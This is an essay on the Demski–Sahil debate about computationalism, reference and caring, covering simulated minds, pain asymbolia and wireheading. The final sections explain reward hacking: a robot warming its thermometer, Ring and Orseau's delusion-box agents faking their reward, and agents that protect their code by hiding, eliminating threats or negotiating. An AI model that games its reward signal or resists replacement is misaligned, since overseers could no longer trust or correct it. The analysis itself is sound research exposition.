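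It would also matter to sim-you to learn that it was in a simulation, even if everything around it was real in Chalmers's sense. Chalmers has put the chance that we ourselves are in a simulation at 25%. Godfrey-Smith argues that a chance this large should affect our decisions in "low-feedback contexts", where we see little of what our choices lead to, such as voting, wills and gifts to charity. For instance, it is not obvious that you should pay to protect a place you will never visit if you might be in a simulation. The alien computer's cooling is an extreme case of low feedback, because sim-you gets no sign of trouble before the end.

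### "You can just tell sim-me"

Demski accepts that an uploaded person who didn't know about the upload wouldn't realize that the computer's temperature mattered. But he thinks this is easy to fix: "you can just tell sim-me!" Even if nobody tells the person, he adds in a footnote, they might work it out from evidence, unless the deception is perfect.

He says the person's concept of brain temperature would then split into two concepts, "simulated brain temperature" and "CPU temperature" (the CPU is the computer's main processor). The person would consider the simulated temperature when asked how warm they wanted their bedroom, and the CPU temperature when asked how warm they wanted the room that housed the computer.

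The concept can split because "my brain" could always mean either the organ inside my skull or the thing I think with. For a person on Earth, both descriptions pick out the same object, so there is no need to choose. For sim-you, the organ inside its skull is a simulated brain that should be at about 37 °C, and the thing it thinks with is arguably a processor that can safely be much hotter. Sim-you's original concept already included the second description, and the news lets sim-you use it to identify the processor.

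Telling sim-you works only if it can understand the message, so it matters that sim-you, unlike Putnam's brain, arrived in the simulation recently. *Skepticism, Externalism and Inference to the Best Explanation* (Briesen, 2008) argues that externalism about meaning answers the sceptic who says you may always have been a brain in a vat, but not the sceptic who says you became one recently. The paper is about what we can know, but the same contrast helps Demski. A recent arrival can think "I am in a simulation" and be right, because its words still have their earthly meanings. When the aliens report that their computer is overheating, sim-you knows what a computer is and what overheating does to it.

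A being that had always lived in the simulation might take the report to be about simulated computers. The philosopher Thomas Nagel, in an objection to Putnam described in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, said that such a being would have a worse problem than doubt, because it might lack the concepts to think the truth about itself. Still, it could begin to think about the world outside by forming the description "whatever is running me", and messages from outside would give it causal contact with the senders. If borrowed reference works as Mandelkern and Linzen suggest, a language model is better placed than this being to refer to real hardware, because its words for processors and cooling fans come from people who build and repair them.

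Another commenter on *Questioning Computationalism* argues that simulated people don't need to be told. He says that many copies of him are probably in simulations already, and that they defend themselves by reasoning about who might be simulating them and why, and by trying to be helpful or interesting to those people. He calls this a direct counterexample to Sahil's prediction that minds "stuck in simulation" won't defend themselves very willfully. It shows that a simulated mind can care about what lies outside the simulation without sensors there. It is a weaker example of effective self-defence, because the copies have to guess what the simulators want, never learn whether their efforts make any difference, and would behave the same way if there were no simulators.

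### Sahil's answer: being told is not being integrated

Sahil agrees that an uploaded person could eventually become integrated with the computer, but he expects this to take much more than a message. *What, if not agency?* points out that Demski, in his reply, already concedes that someone has to do at least a little work to reconnect the person's caring with its object. Beliefs and goals are therefore not perfectly independent of the substrate, though it remains unclear how much work the reconnection would take.

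Sahil expects integration to take a lot of work because of how people learn. He and Demski have argued at length about whether someone could "download kung-fu", as characters do in science fiction. Sahil predicts that a person who acquired the skill without integrating it would suffer from "strange integrity disorders", such as sudden kung-fu seizures or movements that felt disconnected from the rest of them. *What, if not agency?* also compares integration to an equilibrium in game theory, where no player gains by being the only one to change their behaviour. You can't deduce from first principles which side of the road people drive on in an unfamiliar country, because either custom is stable once everyone follows it. The drivers had to settle on one by dealing with one another. If integration is like this, sim-you can't get it from a briefing and has to interact with the computer, its cooling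 system and the people who maintain them until they have all adjusted to one another.

An unnamed reader of Demski's draft objects that the temperature example is "too easy" and suggests a harder one. When people learn that they are made of atoms, they may decide that they care about the pattern the atoms form rather than any particular atom, and go on caring about themselves much as before. This supports Sahil, because it shows that people can learn a profound fact about their substrate without coming to care about the substrate. Sim-you might likewise accept that it is a pattern in a computer and go back to using its blankets.

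But people have good reason not to care about particular atoms, since the body constantly replaces them without harm. When something equally imperceptible can kill them, they often learn to care about it. Nobody can feel the radiation from a hospital X-ray machine, but physicists and doctors found out what it does, so radiographers stand behind screens and wear badges that measure their exposure. Sim-you has the same kind of reason to care about the computer. It already wants to go on living, so once it knows the computer is overheating, it has a motive to ask someone to fix the cooling.

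The radiographers' example also partly supports Sahil. Knowledge of the danger didn't protect anyone reliably until it led to screens, badges, training and inspections, and a tired radiographer who forgets the screen won't feel the radiation. Sim-you could likewise understand its situation perfectly and still forget about the computer for weeks. This suggests that information alone gives poor protection, but not that the other safeguards are especially hard to add. The aliens could supply much of what is missing by giving sim-you a thermometer reading and an alarm.

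Sahil makes a prediction that could settle the matter. According to Demski, Sahil expects a simulated Abram to have difficulty engaging with the outside world, even with some contact with it. Demski expects much less difficulty. No one can upload a person, so neither can point to a test. The kung-fu example doesn't help, because no one can download kung-fu either.

### Replacing neurons one at a time

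Demski finds the same problem in the neuron-replacement case, which he associates with Clark Glymour and Zenon Pylyshyn. Replacing one neuron with a tiny computer would clearly make no difference to a person's conscious awareness. Replacing all the neurons would turn the brain into a digital computer. The philosopher John Searle denied that running a program is enough to produce a mind. If he was right, awareness must disappear during the replacement, either gradually or all at once, but his critics argue that it could not plausibly do so at any point.

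Demski points out that doctors who don't know about the artificial neurons may choose the wrong treatment, or put the person into an MRI scanner, whose strong magnetic field could damage the devices. He thinks the claim that the replacement changes nothing depends on keeping it secret, so the computationalist faces a dilemma. If the engineers tell the person, the person will think and act differently from the original, so the simulation is no longer perfect. If they don't, they have changed the person's substrate without updating the person's ability to care for it.

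A computationalist can accept that the engineers should tell the person. Two systems run the same computation if they would respond the same way to the same inputs. If the engineers falsely told someone with an ordinary brain that all their neurons were artificial, that person would be just as startled and would avoid MRI scanners just as carefully. The person with artificial neurons behaves differently from the original because they have received a different input, which is no evidence that they run a different computation.

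Keeping the secret is a problem here too, but a smaller one than in the alien simulation. The person with artificial neurons still lives in an ordinary body and bedroom, and their blankets still keep that body warm. They are wrong only about how to care for the neurons themselves. That mistake also has little bearing on the dispute with Searle, since a person can be conscious and badly mistaken about their own brain. Aristotle, for example, believed that the brain's function was to cool the blood, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy mentions.

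People with pacemakers already live with a modest version of this arrangement. A pacemaker is an artificial part that keeps its owner alive, and for many years doctors generally kept people who had one out of MRI scanners. Patients carry a card that identifies the device. They usually can't feel its battery running down, and their bodies can't recharge it, so a clinic checks it and surgeons replace it when necessary. In Sahil's sense, the pacemaker is poorly integrated with the patient's body. Yet patients live with one for decades, because they have been told about it and other people help to look after it. This shows that someone can depend on a part they can't feel and still take good care of it, though a pacemaker is far simpler than a brain, so it doesn't show that telling sim-you would be enough.

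### What a computationalist has to give up

Copying a mind onto a new substrate doesn't preserve its ability to think about and care for what it runs on. Computationalists therefore have to give up the premise that beliefs and desires depend only on the brain's computation. They can say instead that beliefs and desires also depend on the computation's history and surroundings. Computers have histories and surroundings too, so under this weaker premise a computer could still have beliefs and desires, but a copy's might not be about the same things as the original's. Anyone who accepts Putnam's Twin Earth argument already accepts that possibility.

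The thought experiment doesn't show how hard it would be to restore what copying loses, because the story ends before anyone tries. Demski's reply identifies an easy first step, and Sahil has given no strong reason to think that a mind like sim-you's would fail at the later ones. But sim-you already has a human's wish to go on living and only needs to direct it at a new object. An AI built from scratch may have no such wish, in which case telling it that its processor is overheating would give it no reason to act.

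## Sensitivity: the difference between detecting something and caring about it

An AI that detects that its processor is overheating but has no reason to act lacks what Sahil calls "sensitivity", a term he now prefers to "referentiality". Sahil wrote in an online comment that being sensitive to something means that its meaningfulness prompts "responsive caring action". He knows that the word doesn't usually imply a response in engineering, but it does when people call someone sensitive.

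A baby is asleep in a room that cools from 20 °C to 14 °C overnight. Engineers call a sensor sensitive if a small change in what it measures produces a large change in its output, and the thermometer on the wall may be very sensitive in that sense. In Sahil's sense, a parent who reads the thermometer and fetches a blanket is sensitive to the baby's discomfort, but the thermometer isn't, and making it more precise wouldn't change that.

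Philosophers of knowledge use the word in yet another sense. In 1981 Robert Nozick proposed that you know something only if your belief is sensitive to the truth, meaning you wouldn't hold it if it were false. If you glance at a stopped clock that shows three when it happens to be three, your belief about the time is true but not sensitive, because you would have believed the same thing ten minutes later. The parent's belief that the room is cold passes Nozick's test, because the thermometer works. A burglar who reads the same thermometer has a belief that also passes, even though he does nothing to warm the baby.

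Sahil's definition doesn't explain what caring is, because it uses the word itself. Steve Petersen, who finds Sahil's project inspiring, asked him what "sensitivity" is. Sahil doubts that any single formal definition would cover all his uses of the word. On its website, his group, Groundless, counts unfairness as insensitivity to differences, lack of freedom as insensitivity to truth, and death as an extreme insensitivity to someone's being alive. A word this broad can describe almost any harm, so it is most useful when Sahil says who is insensitive to what.

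### Attention without concern

One critic asked whether a misaligned AI lacks sensitivity or just has different goals from ours. The critic wrote that a hostile superintelligence would be "extremely sensitive to context, just in the service of its own goals".

Sahil agreed that such an AI would be very aware of context, and thought this could make abuse, isolation and dependence much worse. A torture chamber designed for you personally is probably worse than a standard one. But he said that someone moved only by their own goals is insensitive to yours. A con artist may remember the birthday of a widow's late husband and change his tone when she worries about money, responding in great detail to her circumstances without caring at all about her interests.

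*What, if not agency?* uses "indifference" in a similarly broad way. It counts even a person who hates you as indifferent to you, because your preferences don't move that person in the way you would wish. This usage is odd, since a torturer pays close attention to whether you are in pain. But it shows that a response counts as sensitivity in Sahil's sense only if it serves the thing it responds to.

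Under this definition, the critic's two alternatives no longer compete. An AI whose goals conflict with yours is insensitive to your goals by definition, but that doesn't explain where its goals came from or how to change them. The critic accepted the definition, suggested "adaptability" as a separate word for the narrower skill, and pointed out that you can understand someone's idea of goodness very well and do the opposite. Sahil tends to join understanding and caring, using "internalization" to mean both deep knowledge and deep caring.

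He makes one claim in the exchange that doesn't depend on definitions, that giving existing machinery more local information won't make it respond caringly. The example of the con artist supports this claim, because each new fact he learns about the widow makes him more dangerous to her.

### Common concerns and Egan's law

Sahil uses "reality" to mean the concerns people share, so learning more physics wouldn't necessarily bring an AI into it. He explains why these concerns are stable with Egan's law, "it all adds up to normality", named after the science-fiction writer Greg Egan. People usually apply the law to theories. Apples fell the same way after Einstein as before, so any new physics has to predict falling apples. Sahil applies it to what people care about, remarking in *Questioning Computationalism* that nobody puts off seeing a friend because the friend is now made of totally different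 atoms.

Sahil says that each of us has a "theory of equality", an idea of which differences matter. A friend whose atoms have been replaced is still the same friend. A banknote is as good as any other of the same value, but many people would be upset to learn that a jeweller had swapped their wedding ring for an exact copy. Treating two things as interchangeable shows that you don't care about the differences between them, so Sahil is suspicious when someone says that a simulation would do equally well.

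Egan's law is much safer as a rule about theories than as a rule about concerns. No new theory can change the fact that the apples fell, but people do sometimes begin to care about new things when they learn new facts. Parents now sterilize bottles to kill bacteria that nobody knew about 400 years ago, though Sahil could answer that they still care about the baby, as parents always did. That answer is harder to give for someone who learns how farmers keep pigs and begins to care about pigs. An anonymous reader of Demski's draft asked Sahil to specify where the law has exceptions. Sahil says it is difficult to care about something you haven't had the inclination and freedom to "befriend". This might allow for the pigs, but we can't use it to predict what people can befriend.

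Sahil argues that giving a machine more sensors wouldn't make it try to preserve itself at the level they detect, just as a person who could sense subatomic particles still wouldn't try to preserve themselves at that level. Demski objects that this generalizes from one kind of mind and one kind of object to nearly all minds and objects. Sahil agrees that it does, but defends the argument by saying that science is very bad at creating conscious feeling. For anyone who dislikes that topic, he suggests the more modest test of whether a technology could create a lasting friendship between two animals. He says domestication only created the conditions in which such bonds could form.

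The human case shows that detecting something needn't make you care about it. It is weaker evidence about how hard it would be to design a mind with a particular concern, because nothing in human evolution or upbringing favoured people who looked after their own particles. Domestication also counts partly against Sahil. Breeders had no theory of friendship, but they produced dogs that are devoted to people by repeatedly choosing which animals to breed.

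### Why Sahil avoids "grounding"

Sahil would be uneasy with "grounded reference" as a summary of what he thinks intelligence needs, because reference in the ordinary sense leaves out caring and grounding suggests a foundation. His community has had several names, including Live Theory and Autostructures, and *Management of Substrate-Sensitive AI Capabilities (MoSSAIC)* gives its most recent one as Groundless. On its website, the group rejects fixed foundations for AI alignment. It holds that facts and moral values arise in dependence on each other and have no independent essence, a view it connects with the Buddhist teaching of dependent origination.

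The character FGF says that the brain's rich ties to the body are "for grounding my references". Sahil accepts this only if "grounding" already includes the kind of caring that people and animals do. He says the word "physical" is as irrelevant as "real". A computer belongs to the same world as people, but people "can't really talk to its caring".

Ordinary life gives him some support. A child may cry when a virtual pet dies and feel nothing for the device it lived on. If people could care only about what was real, the child should find it easier to care about the device than about the pet.

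Demski suspects this disagreement is partly about words, since he uses "symbol grounding" as a name for the problem of reference. He is right that a word can be tied to a thing without resting on any ultimate foundation. But Sahil's choice of words matters in practice. By some of the accounts described earlier, connecting a language model to cameras and a robot arm may ground its words, and Sahil would still ask whether the system cared about anything it saw.

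### The span of a mind

Sahil thinks it is hard to extend a mind's reach, the range of things it can know and care about. FGF explains this with an image from linear algebra. Take the vectors (1, 0, 0) and (0, 1, 0). You may multiply each by any number and add the results:

a(1, 0, 0) + b(0, 1, 0) = (a, b, 0)

You can reach (5,000, −300, 0) by adding and scaling the two vectors, but you can never reach (0, 0, 1), because the last number is always zero. The points you can reach are the span of the two vectors, and the vectors are its basis. In FGF's comparison, the basis is what a creature already has at stake, and the span is everything it can come to care about from there. FGF puts Jupiter within the span of human care, although nobody's life depends on it. But you wouldn't be horrified if someone moved twenty molecules in your stomach, though a tiny creature living among them might be.

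Sahil's example of something outside the span is caring whether a painting is harmonious in colours you can't imagine. Human vision fits the metaphor of a span quite well. Most people have three kinds of colour receptor, so three numbers can describe any colour they see. Many birds have a fourth kind, and no mixture of the human three can produce what it adds. Sahil allows that you might still learn about these colours by befriending a bird and seeing how it reacts to them.

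He uses the example to argue that giving language models what they lack is like adding a new colour rather than curing colour blindness. Demski answers that nobody has shown that adding a colour is hard, or that the faults of language models resemble a missing colour. He also thinks the example draws attention to the wrong achievement. Humans suddenly became powerful when they learned to make invisible light visible, he says, but species don't when they gain a colour. Microscopes, telescopes and thermometers have extended what people can study by translating things they can't sense into things they can. For example, a camera can record ultraviolet light and display it as blue. The user sees no new colour but can study the markings on a petal that guide bees to the nectar.

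FGF answers that the microscope only shows that microscopic things were already within our span. This makes the idea of a span much less useful. With vectors, you can calculate whether a point is in the span before you try to reach it. Nobody can do this for minds, so FGF can say after any success that the thing was always within reach. CGF complains that FGF can't predict an agent's span, and Sahil replies in a footnote that he has "costatistical suggestions, rather than fundamental suggestions".

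The word comes from Sahil's "cosecond law", a counterpart for caring to the second law of thermodynamics. Physicists once treated the second law as absolute but later came to see it as statistical. Milk could in principle separate from coffee, but the chance is too small to consider. Sahil thinks new caring connections are improbable in a similar way, and he calls the exceptions "caring miracles". But physicists can estimate how unlikely the milk is to separate by counting the possible arrangements of its molecules. Sahil offers nothing similar to count, so his law expresses a judgement about how hard it is to create care without giving independent support for it.

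He also concedes that "anything I can refer to, I can care about!" For example, he could decide to care about a single atom for the next five minutes and watch it through an electron microscope. His claim is then about which concerns arise naturally and endure, and a span, which has a fixed limit, is no longer a very good image for it.

### Map-like and blueprint-like care

Demski's main answer is that Sahil conflates two kinds of care. Map-like care is concern to represent a thing correctly, and blueprint-like care is concern to make it a certain way. If a surveyor's plan of a house shows a window where there is a solid wall, the surveyor corrects the plan, but if an architect's blueprint shows the window, the builder cuts a hole in the wall. Demski explains in *Teleosemantics!* that you can improve the fit between a map and its territory by changing either of them. It is a map mainly because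 you adjust it rather than the territory.

Demski considers map-like care quite easy to achieve. CGF gives the example of a program that plays the board game Go and has studied a library of human games. If it were clever enough, it might start to guess things about the people who played them, without wanting those people to do well. Sahil asks why Demski, who is intelligent enough to know Sahil, doesn't care which atoms Sahil is made of. Demski replies that CGF's claim was about how many things an intelligent mind forms beliefs about, while Sahil is objecting that we don't care about many of those things. Both claims can be true, because a mind can form beliefs about things it doesn't care about.

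We have good reason to expect map-like care to be easier to come by than blueprint-like care, because accurate maps help minds with very different aims. A map of a river is useful whether you want to bridge the river, fish in it or poison it, but it doesn't determine which of these you choose. Demski says he meant his own version of the cosecond law to apply only to blueprint-like care. He therefore agrees with Sahil that this kind is hard to come by in general, though he thinks a reward signal may be able to supply it.

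The distinction clarifies the argument about instruments. Microscopes greatly extended people's map-like care, but they extended blueprint-like care mostly where people already had a concern, as when doctors who wanted their patients to live learned to kill bacteria. The two kinds of care also affect each other. The parents of a child with a nut allergy soon learn a lot about food labels because they want the child to be safe.

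Sahil and Demski also disagree about how far caring about one thing can lead you to look after others. Sahil says that things you don't value for their own sake tend to decay through neglect, though he allows that not every part of a system needs to be valued in this way. Demski thinks it matters little whether you value something for itself or as a means, so long as you care about it strongly enough. If Demski is right, someone who wants to live, and who knows that infected wounds can kill, should look after a wound that doesn't hurt. Both men cite people whose wounds don't hurt in support of their views.

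### No pain, and pain without concern

FGF says that people born without pain often die before reaching adulthood. In a footnote, Demski calls the condition "congenital pain asymbolia" and describes people who can detect pain but have no inner motive to avoid it. This account combines two conditions. People with congenital insensitivity to pain get no pain signal from birth, usually because of a genetic mutation. People with pain asymbolia still recognize pain but don't mind it, typically after brain damage. The claim about early deaths applies to the first condition.

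The most detailed figures are for a form of congenital insensitivity to pain in which people also can't sweat. *Clinical and genetic characteristics of three patients with congenital insensitivity to pain* (2024) combines three new cases with 178 from earlier publications. Of the 181 patients, 75% had mutilated themselves (such as by biting), 64% had broken bones or deformed joints, and 24% had repeated infections. In addition, 89% had repeated fevers and 75% had an intellectual disability.

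*Multidisciplinary Approach for Dental Management of Congenital Insensitivity to Pain with Anhidrosis* (2026) cites earlier observations that nearly 20% of affected children died before the age of three. It credits earlier diagnosis, close monitoring and specialist care with considerably improving outcomes since then. It also notes that the fevers can quickly become fatal. Some of the danger therefore comes from the body's inability to cool itself, rather than from a failure to feel pain or care about it.

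Pain asymbolia is even less well documented. In 1928, the Viennese doctors Paul Schilder and Erwin Stengel described a patient who could tell sharp from blunt objects all over her body but didn't seem to find painful stimuli unpleasant. She never pulled her arm away with any force when they pricked, pinched or struck her, and never tried to avoid the examiner. Schilder had recorded eleven cases by 1930, according to *Pain asymbolia* (2020), and *Deep Brain Stimulation of the Posterior Insula in Chronic Pain* (2021) puts the total so far at about 30.

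In the best-known modern study, from 1988, Berthier and colleagues examined six stroke patients. All six could identify a stimulus as painful. *Pain suffering and the self. An active allostatic inference explanation* (2024) recounts that they didn't withdraw from it, react with normal emotion, or flinch at threatening gestures. Five also ignored spoken threats. The patients seemed unconcerned about their condition and unable to learn to protect themselves.

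The philosopher Nikola Grahek took asymbolia to show that the sensation of pain, which lets you know where and how something hurts, is separable from the unpleasantness that makes you want it to stop. He thought asymbolic patients have only the sensation, and that it can't move anyone to act on its own. Colin Klein disagrees about what these patients lack. He thinks a pain is like an order to protect a part of your body, and that asymbolic patients receive the order as clearly as anyone else. In his view, they don't obey it because they no longer care about their bodies in the way that gives such orders their force.

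The patients' indifference to threats favours Klein's account. A raised fist causes no pain, so losing a part of pain doesn't directly explain why they failed to flinch. Grahek's defenders could reply that people who don't mind pain have little to fear from a fist, but they would still have reason to fear injury. For a machine that detects damage and ignores it, Grahek's account suggests adding an unpleasant part to the signal, while Klein's suggests that improving the signal won't help unless the machine already cares about its body.

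However, this evidence comes from only six patients. *Preserved emotional awareness of pain in a patient with extensive bilateral damage* notes that the researchers tested them soon after their strokes, and that the damage often spread beyond the insula, the brain area thought to be responsible. It found no later study that had replicated the result. The patient it describes had lost much of the insula on both sides, along with other areas involved in emotion, and still responded emotionally to pain. This casts more doubt on which brain damage causes asymbolia than on whether the condition exists, but it is a reason not to rely much on the details.

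### Missing information or missing care?

According to *What, if not agency?*, Sahil argues that people with congenital insensitivity know they should look after themselves but suffer from akrasia, the failure to do what you judge best. He concludes that a mind can be highly intelligent without a matching tendency to preserve itself, and he expects an otherwise superintelligent AI to be like this. The problems Groundless anticipates in AI include akrasia and an inability to self-protect. Demski isn't sure that the patients are akratic, since they may just not know when they are hurt.

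Much of the medical evidence supports Demski. *Spectrum of neuropathic skeletal injuries in children* (2025) reports that the injuries typically follow minor accidents and go unnoticed because the child can't feel them. Recent patients' better survival also suggests that information matters, since close monitoring gives a family some of the warnings that pain would have given.

But the patients do get some information about their injuries. Their sense of touch and pressure is unimpaired, according to *Congenital Insensitivity to Pain with Anhidrosis (CIPA)* (2011), and a child who bites a finger can see it bleed. Intellectual disability doesn't explain every case either. *Neglected painless wounds in a child with congenital insensitivity to pain* (Akhaddar and Malih, 2014) describes a 13-year-old with normal mental development who had injured himself since his first years. He had lost a toe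 and part of a finger by the time his mother brought him in with infected wounds. *Optical genome mapping identifies a homozygous deletion in the non-coding region* (2024) describes a boy who had normal comprehension as a toddler but bit himself and fractured his skull several times by knocking his head.

Both boys began hurting themselves when they were too young to know better, so these cases don't show akrasia either. *Congenital insensitivity to pain and anhidrosis* (2011) attributes many of these patients' wounds to curiosity. Other toddlers are curious too, but they stop after the first hard bite because it hurts. Demski similarly says that people without normal pain lack a kind of feedback that would rule out bad hypotheses. Pain lets you detect that something is wrong, makes you want to stop it, and helps you learn not to do it again. Children with congenital insensitivity lack all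 three effects, so their injury rates can't show which absence does the most harm.

A better test would be to see what an intelligent adult with the condition does after learning from an X-ray that her ankle is broken. If she rests it, her problem was missing information. If she keeps walking on it while agreeing that she shouldn't, she is akratic, as Sahil says. Demski's doubt is reasonable until someone collects this kind of evidence.

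Asymbolia gives Sahil better support, because the patients have the information and still don't protect themselves. But they don't seem akratic, since an akratic person thinks they ought to act, and Berthier's patients weren't troubled by their condition at all. Demski accepts that when people with asymbolia lose a basic concern, they also lose the care that should have followed from wanting to live. He thinks this happens because evolution didn't prepare people to manage without minding pain, and that a differently built mind might manage well.

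Sahil would look for the answer in the body's cells, which he thinks of as little animals that care. Demski objects that the cells' concerns may not reach the whole person. Sahil answers that a person is "trillions of little animals", rather than something made of them, and that their constant dialogue can replace a single set of inborn expectations. Asymbolia supports Demski's objection. The patient's living cells still repair the skin where the needle went in, but the patient doesn't mind the needle. Sahil can say that the stroke broke the integration between the cells and the person. But then living parts aren't enough to make the whole care, and he still has to explain what integration adds.

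## Wireheading, and whether an intelligence without reference resembles it

The asymbolic patients received a pain signal and didn't act on it. In wireheading, the reverse failure, an agent pursues a signal and ignores what the signal should indicate. The animals and theoretical agents that wirehead are much busier than the contented, idle intelligence suggested by Sahil's phrase "wireheaded blissed-out".

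### Rats with electrodes

The psychologist James Olds discovered the effect by accident. He had put a rat in an open field and was pressing a button to send brief shocks into its brain when he noticed that the rat kept going back to where it had received the last shock (National Academy of Sciences, *James Olds*, 1999). Olds and Milner published the discovery in *Positive reinforcement produced by electrical stimulation of septal area and other regions* (1954).

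Olds (1958), in *Self-Stimulation of the Brain*, describes rats that soon learned to shock themselves by pressing a pedal, which sent a current through an electrode in the brain for up to half a second. Pressing it never gave them anything else. When the pedal did nothing, a rat stepped on it about 25 times in the first hour, because the pedal was in front of the box's only opening, and no more than about five times an hour after that. When the electrode was in a rewarding place, the rate rose to at least 200 an hour. It often reached 5,000 when the electrode was towards the back of the hypothalamus, a region deep in the brain. One rat pressed the pedal more than 2,000 times an hour for 26 hours, slept, and then carried on at the same rate.

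Olds wondered whether the small box was making the rats press the pedal compulsively, so he put the pedal at the end of a maze. The rats' first run took more than 100 seconds on average on the first day but only 12 on the fourth, even though they had not yet had the pedal's shock that day to remind them of it. He also made rats cross a grid that shocked their feet. Well-fed rats endured far more pain to reach the pedal than rats that hadn't eaten for 24 hours did to reach food.

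The current seems to excite cells that normally respond to things like food and sex, so the rat gets the signal without the food or the mate. After its first shock, a rat with a well-placed electrode would search the corners of the box and handle whatever was in its path until it hit the pedal again. But the appetite for the current is sometimes limited. A rat with an electrode in part of the forebrain pressed the pedal 1,000 times a day, whether it had access for one hour or all 24. The experiments show that rats worked hard, learned a route and put up with pain, but not that any of them felt bliss.

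### A robot and a thermometer

A simple calculation shows why a machine might do something similar. Suppose a robot earns 10 points when a thermometer reads 20 °C. It can heat the room, which costs 2 points and works 90% of the time, or hold the thermometer in a warm gripper, which costs 1 point and always works. If the thermometer's reading determines the score, the two options are worth:

- Heating the room: 0.9 × 10 − 2 = 7
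- Warming the thermometer: 10 − 1 = 9

The robot will warm the thermometer. Suppose its makers instead score each option by the room temperature the robot predicts. Heating the room still scores 7, but warming the thermometer scores 0 − 1 = −1, because the robot predicts the room will stay cold.

The robot has the same beliefs in both cases. It knows how heaters and thermometers work, and it knows that a warm gripper won't heat the room. So wireheading can result from a correct prediction and a score that depends on the wrong thing, without any mistake about the world.

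The makers could leave the scoring alone and put the thermometer in a cage. If the robot then loses 4 points by reaching the thermometer, warming it earns only 6 overall, and the robot will heat the room instead. This works only while tampering loses the robot more than 3 points, and a stronger or cleverer robot may lose only 2 by opening the cage. Scoring the predicted state of the room more thoroughly removes the incentive to tamper, but, as *Wireheading, the Delusion Box and Model-Based Utility Functions* points out, it requires the agent to have an accurate model of its environment.

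### The delusion box

Ring and Orseau generalized the problem in *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents* (2011). They start from AIXI, an idealized agent that considers every computable environment consistent with its experience, gives simpler ones more weight, and takes the action with the highest expected total reward. No computer could run AIXI, but it shows what an agent would do if it reasoned without error. *Delusion Box* notes that Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, had already argued that AIXI would find ways to control its reward channel.

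Ring and Orseau imagine a box between the world and the agent's inputs. At each step, the agent chooses an action to take in the world and a program for the box to run on whatever the world sends back. At first the box passes everything on unchanged, but the agent can program it to report anything at all. They consider four kinds of agent that have learned enough to suspect that the box is there:

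| Agent | What it maximizes | What it does with the box |
|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement-learning | The reward in its inputs, from 0 to 1 | Sets the reward to 1 at every step |
| Goal-seeking | Reaching a goal, defined by what it observes, as soon as possible | Shows itself the observations that count as success |
| Prediction-seeking | Correct predictions of its next input | Feeds itself a sequence that it can easily predict |
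| Knowledge-seeking | What it learns about its environment | Avoids using it consistently, because its own program can't teach it much |

The case of the reinforcement-learning agent takes only a little algebra. Let P be the probability it gives to the box's existence, and let r be the average reward it expects if the box exists but it doesn't use it. Using the box is worth at least P per step, because the agent gets 1 if the box is there. Not using it is worth at most Pr + (1 − P), which generously assumes a perfect reward if there is no box. The agent will therefore start using the box no later than when

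P > 1/(2 − r).

An agent that expects a reward of 0.5 from its proper task will switch by the time it is about 67% sure of the box, and one that expects 0.9 will switch by the time it is about 91% sure. Doing well at the task can delay the switch but won't prevent it unless the task already gives the maximum reward.

Ring and Orseau compare the agent's use of the delusion box to human drug use, but they note that the reinforcement-learning agent falsifies only its reward, so it can still reason and receive information about the world. The goal-seeking and prediction-seeking agents have to replace their observations, so they stop receiving that information.

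The knowledge-seeking agent is the only one that behaves as its designers would expect, and Ring and Orseau conclude that it may be the best basis for a general AI. In Demski's terms, it has map-like care about everything but blueprint-like care only for its own knowledge. It might study a freezing bedroom closely without turning on the heater. So an agent can avoid wireheading, learn as much as possible about the world, and still not share human concerns.

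### What the agents do when they can die

Nothing can harm the agents in this first version of the model. Ring and Orseau then allow the environment to read and rewrite an agent's code. In the simple case they analyse, the environment can replace the reinforcement-learning agent only with a "simpleton" that always takes the same action and sets the box's output to 0. The agent gets a reward of 1 at every step while its own code survives. Only losing that code can reduce its reward, so its best policy is the same as that of an agent whose sole aim is to preserve its code.

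The other two agents that delude themselves also have a reason to survive, but they have to give up information to use the box. The goal-seeking agent may make itself safe first, which Ring and Orseau suggest it could do by hiding, eliminating threats or negotiating. The prediction-seeking agent has a harder choice, because it needs information about the world to avoid danger, but surprising information causes prediction errors. It may therefore find the box very attractive even when using it is risky.

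These results count against the view that a wireheaded AI is harmless. Sahil predicts that such an AI would disintegrate. He calls this "poof", the counterpart of "FOOM", the widely discussed scenario in which an AI improves itself rapidly while keeping its values stable. He thinks both predictions come from the same arguments, with different assumptions about representation and reality. He expects disintegration because he thinks that whatever an agent doesn't value for its own sake decays. But the reinforcement-learning agent protects its code without valuing it for its own sake, because its rewards depend on the code.

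Sahil also asks why people who fear FOOM think it is hard to give a machine human values but assume that it will easily acquire a sense of identity and protect itself. One possible answer, illustrated by Ring and Orseau's agent, is that survival is useful for obtaining almost any reward, so self-protection can follow from a goal that doesn't mention it. Caring about people doesn't follow from most goals in this way.

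However, their model takes for granted much of what Sahil considers difficult. An external, infinitely fast device runs the agent's code, so the agent has no processor that could overheat or cooling system to maintain. The equivalence also holds strictly only for an agent that already knows its environment completely, though Ring and Orseau expect a learning agent to approach the same behaviour. They therefore give a reason to expect a wireheaded agent to protect whatever it knows it depends on, but they don't show that it would discover what it depends on or be competent at maintaining it.

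### Why experience can't rule it out

Demski argues in *Questioning Computationalism* that experience can't make a reinforcement-learning agent certain that the reward signal isn't what matters. The agent "will never rule out a hypothesis saying wireheading is good", just as no mortal can entirely rule out hypotheses about life after death.

The robot with the thermometer shows why. Suppose it starts out 99% confident that it earns points for a warm room, and gives 1% to the wireheading hypothesis, that it earns them for a reading of 20 °C. In ordinary use, the thermometer reads 20 °C only when the room is at 20 °C, so both hypotheses predict the same points, and after 1,000 warm days the odds are still 99 to 1. To tell the hypotheses apart, the robot has to warm the thermometer in a cold room. If it then receives 10 points, the result fits the wireheading hypothesis and contradicts the other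 one.

The robot could instead treat points as evidence of what its makers want, and conclude that 10 points for a cold room must be a fault in the equipment. Similarly, a person whose bank mistakenly adds £1,000 to her account doesn't conclude that she has earned it. But the points don't favour this interpretation, so the robot must already be disposed to accept it. This is what Demski means when he says that the "work of sanity" shifts to the prior, the assumptions an agent starts with.

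Demski wrote a short exchange about wireheading in a footnote. FGF says that it won't happen at lower levels of intelligence, but that as engineers search a larger space of hypotheses, they can't exclude the ones that involve trying to control the reward signal. CGF answers that animals have the same problem, since the concept of wireheading came from biology.

CGF is right that living matter offers no reliable protection against wireheading. Olds's rats were made entirely of self-maintaining cells, and they still crossed an electrified grid to get electrical stimulation of their brains. Integration between a body and its parts therefore doesn't make wireheading impossible.

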